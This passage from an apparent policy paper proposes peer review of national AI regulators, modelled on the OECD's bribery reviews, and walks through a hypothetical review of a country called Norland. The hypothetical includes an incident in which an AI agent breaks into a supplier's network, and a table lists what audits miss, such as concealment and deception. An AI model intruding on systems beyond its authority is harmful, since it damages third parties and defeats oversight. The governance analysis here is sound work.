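The OECD's rules for bribery reviews forbid examiners to share confidential information outside the team and require them to delete it after the group adopts the report. OECD staff may keep it until the country's next evaluation. Records about AI models need stricter handling. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean room" and the "clean team" from company mergers. A clean room is a closed environment for reading sensitive material, and members of a clean team take no part in decisions where knowing that material would create a conflict of interest. Reviewers might read a developer's records on a monitored computer at its offices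 and take away only notes that both sides have checked.

The published report should describe the regulator's failings in full and name the models involved, but omit details that would help someone break into a system or build a weapon. The secretariat should decide what to remove, using a short list of accepted reasons that does not include embarrassment, and mark each place where it removes something. If the government made these decisions, it could remove the worst finding by calling it a security risk.

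### Evidence from outsiders

No one has tested whether outside evidence changes conduct, but AI reviewers would know much less without it. For example, an independent researcher may have found a fault that the developer never reported to its regulator. The OECD publicly calls for written submissions at the start of each bribery review, and an AI review could easily do the same.

Employees of AI developers may know the most, and they take the greatest risk by speaking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a draft treaty, points out that nuclear safeguards do nothing to protect informants from retaliation by their own governments. The EU already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of its AI Act. Members of an AI review should have to offer similar protection. Employees should also be able to write directly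 to the secretariat, because a ministry might pass their names to the company.

### Follow-up and timing

Follow-up, the best-supported feature, would have to be faster than in the OECD's bribery reviews. The OECD gives a country two years to report back, and in that time an AI developer may replace every model the reviewers looked at. An AI review should set a separate deadline for each recommendation, perhaps a few months for a new procedure and a year or more for a law.

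An AI review could also reverse the Working Group's rule that members must agree to each new measure, so that a missed deadline leads to the next step unless members vote to stop it. Trager and colleagues make a similar argument about trade restrictions. If states must write enforcement into their laws before joining, enforcement happens by default, and anyone who wants to avoid it must persuade governments to change the rules. They acknowledge that launching such an agreement would take more political will.

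Choosing the best interval between reviews is mostly guesswork. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra checks after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Governments can't review one another that often, so a full review every two years, with short reviews in between, would be a reasonable compromise.

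Developers release models too often for every release to trigger a short review. A review could instead start when the first model passes an agreed level of capability, or when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers. The secretariat or any three members should be able to start the review, because allies of the reviewed state could block it if the decision had to be unanimous.

The founders could also draw lots for the order of the first reviews. Researchers could then compare states already reviewed with those still waiting, which is rarely possible in existing regimes. The comparison would be rough with so few states, but it would require almost no resources.

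### A hypothetical review

Suppose a country called Norland hosts one leading AI developer and joins the review in 2027. The review team has nine members: two officials from each of two examining countries, two secretariat staff, and specialists in model testing, information security and company management.

| Date | Step | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2028 | Secretariat names the team | Questionnaire and public call for evidence |
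| 14 February | Government and outsiders reply | Self-assessment, company audits, incident log, submissions |
| 28 February–10 March | Team visits Norland | Interview notes and records read in a clean room |
| 10 April | Government and developer receive the draft | Draft report |
| 24 April | Both send corrections | List of disputed facts |
| 8 May | All members receive the draft | Revised draft, with any disagreement marked |
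| 29 May | Members question the government and adopt the report | Final report and recommendations |
| 5 June | Secretariat publishes | Report and government's reply |

The review takes 22 weeks from start to publication, compared with 39 weeks from start to plenary in the OECD's timetable for bribery reviews. The shorter timetable leaves less time for translation or late replies.

In the first week of the visit, the team meets the AI regulator and the government's testing institute. In the second, the specialists work at the developer's offices while the officials talk to researchers, customers and former employees. The team follows three decisions: the release of the newest public model, the handling of an incident in which an AI agent broke into a supplier's network, and the use of an unreleased model inside the company. It includes the unreleased model because, as Brundage and colleagues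 warn, auditors can find a company's main product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere.

The team finds that the regulator checked the public release properly. But the company reported the incident after 50 days, although the law allows only 15, and the regulator imposed no penalty. The regulator had never heard of the internal model, because its powers begin only when a company puts a model on sale. The report makes three recommendations:

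| Recommendation | Deadline | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise late incident reports | 5 September 2028 | Published procedure and a dated list of incidents |
| Hire 15 more technical inspectors | 5 March 2029 | Staff records |
| Give the regulator powers over models in internal use | 5 December 2029 | Law in force and a first inspection |

If Norland misses the first deadline, the chair writes to the responsible minister by 5 October. If nothing changes, the ambassador has to explain the delay to the other members in December. The group then issues a public statement in March 2029, and in June it advises governments to make extra checks before they buy the developer's models. This last step copies the due diligence warning that the Working Group threatened to issue before the UK passed the Bribery Act. It would give the developer a reason to press its government for reform.

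In October 2028 the developer releases a model that exceeds an agreed capability level, which triggers a short review. Three members of the original team spend four weeks checking whether the regulator followed its own procedure, mostly by reading its files. They do not retest the model. The next full review begins in January 2030.

A full review takes 90 person-weeks if each of the nine members spends ten weeks on it. Reviewing eight such countries every two years would mean four full reviews a year, which would require nine full-time reviewers working 40 weeks each, plus a few more for short reviews. That is a small staff, but the specialists would be hard to recruit because AI companies want the same people.

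### Whether the major powers would join

The United States and China would face the most scrutiny in an international review of AI, but neither joined the September 2026 appeal for control of the most advanced models. Britain, France, Japan and India also stayed out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that states' incentives may depend heavily on this gap. The leading country may fear that a review will slow it down, and the other may suspect that the rules will keep it behind.

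*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether a durable global regime is possible. It advises the United States to build a domestic system that other countries could adopt later.

Willing states could start a review on their own, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could later expand. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The UN's dialogue on AI meets again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

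The founders could offer the leading powers extra influence. The IAEA guarantees seats on its board to the ten countries the board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. SCSP, an American think tank, has proposed peer review of national AI regulators within a body where a state's votes would depend on how many leading developers it hosts.

A group without the United States and China could not examine the governments that oversee most of the leading AI developers. Its reviews might still improve oversight elsewhere and show that peer review works. Offering the United States extra votes might persuade it to join but deter countries that would get few.

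States could also leave after a bad report. In April 2022 the OECD suspended Russia from its Working Group on Bribery over the invasion of Ukraine but kept monitoring it under the Anti-Bribery Convention (OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*). If an AI review rested only on a political declaration, a state that left would have no treaty duty to accept further monitoring.

### Whether reviewers would leak secrets

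Past negotiators have cared a great deal about leaks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that inspection methods have had to avoid exposing security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Brundage and colleagues report thefts of research from at least two leading AI developers, so AI companies also have reason to worry about leaks.

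Reviewing governments reduces the risk of leaks because reviewers mostly need to know what the regulator knew and did. They don't need a copy of the model or the company's training method. Clean rooms can protect the more sensitive records, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would make leaks by its agency's staff a crime. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects both sides' information during a test, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

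Examiners remember what they read, and they return to jobs in their own governments. Criminal penalties would deter few of them from telling their intelligence services what they read, because their own governments would have to prosecute. Permanent staff are somewhat safer, so the rules could let only them see the most sensitive records. Other members would then find it harder to judge whether a mild report was justified, since fewer people would have seen the evidence.

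### Whether a good report would give false assurance

A favourable report could do harm if ministers and customers take it as proof that a country's models are safe. Brundage and colleagues divide company audits into four levels of assurance and explain what each could miss:

| Assurance | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
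| Moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception or compromised hardware |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they thought that only limited assurance was achievable immediately, and that the two highest levels might become possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

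Reviewers who rely on these audits will miss whatever the auditors missed. They can reduce this risk by judging the regulator without certifying any model, and by naming in their report the systems and the level of audit they relied on. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has given a model access to new tools.

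Many readers would ignore these conditions. A minister can quote one favourable sentence and leave out the rest, and expired reports will stay online. The cheaper audits also can't rule out deliberate deception, which is many critics' main worry. The review would therefore be better at exposing careless oversight than at catching a company determined to cheat.

### Whether development would move elsewhere

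OpenAI has warned that strict rules will drive AI development to countries with weaker ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the wider argument that safety must give way to speed, and says the "wild west" of Chinese AI is largely a myth. The bribery research is more worrying, because firms outside the convention seem to have bribed more as their competitors bribed less.

Leading developers would find it hard to relocate quickly. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), only a few countries have the computing power, energy and skilled people to build the most advanced models. If those countries joined the review, a developer would have few places to go. Members could also promise not to undercut one another's rules. Trager and colleagues describe groups of states that control exports of weapons technology and have a "no undercut" policy, which stops buyers from shopping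 around for a willing seller. Reviewers could check whether a government had relaxed its AI rules to attract a developer.

Customers can switch providers much more easily than developers can move. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that severe limits on access could push users towards informal channels and providers outside Western rules. Training could also spread, because developers might hide data centres or split the work between several, and smugglers already trade in AI chips.

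Reviewers could at least measure leakage by recording, before the first review, where businesses in member countries get their models. If developers outside the regime then gained customers fastest in countries that had tightened their rules, the tighter rules would be a likely reason. Members could respond by restricting those developers' access to their markets, but businesses that depended on the models would probably resist.
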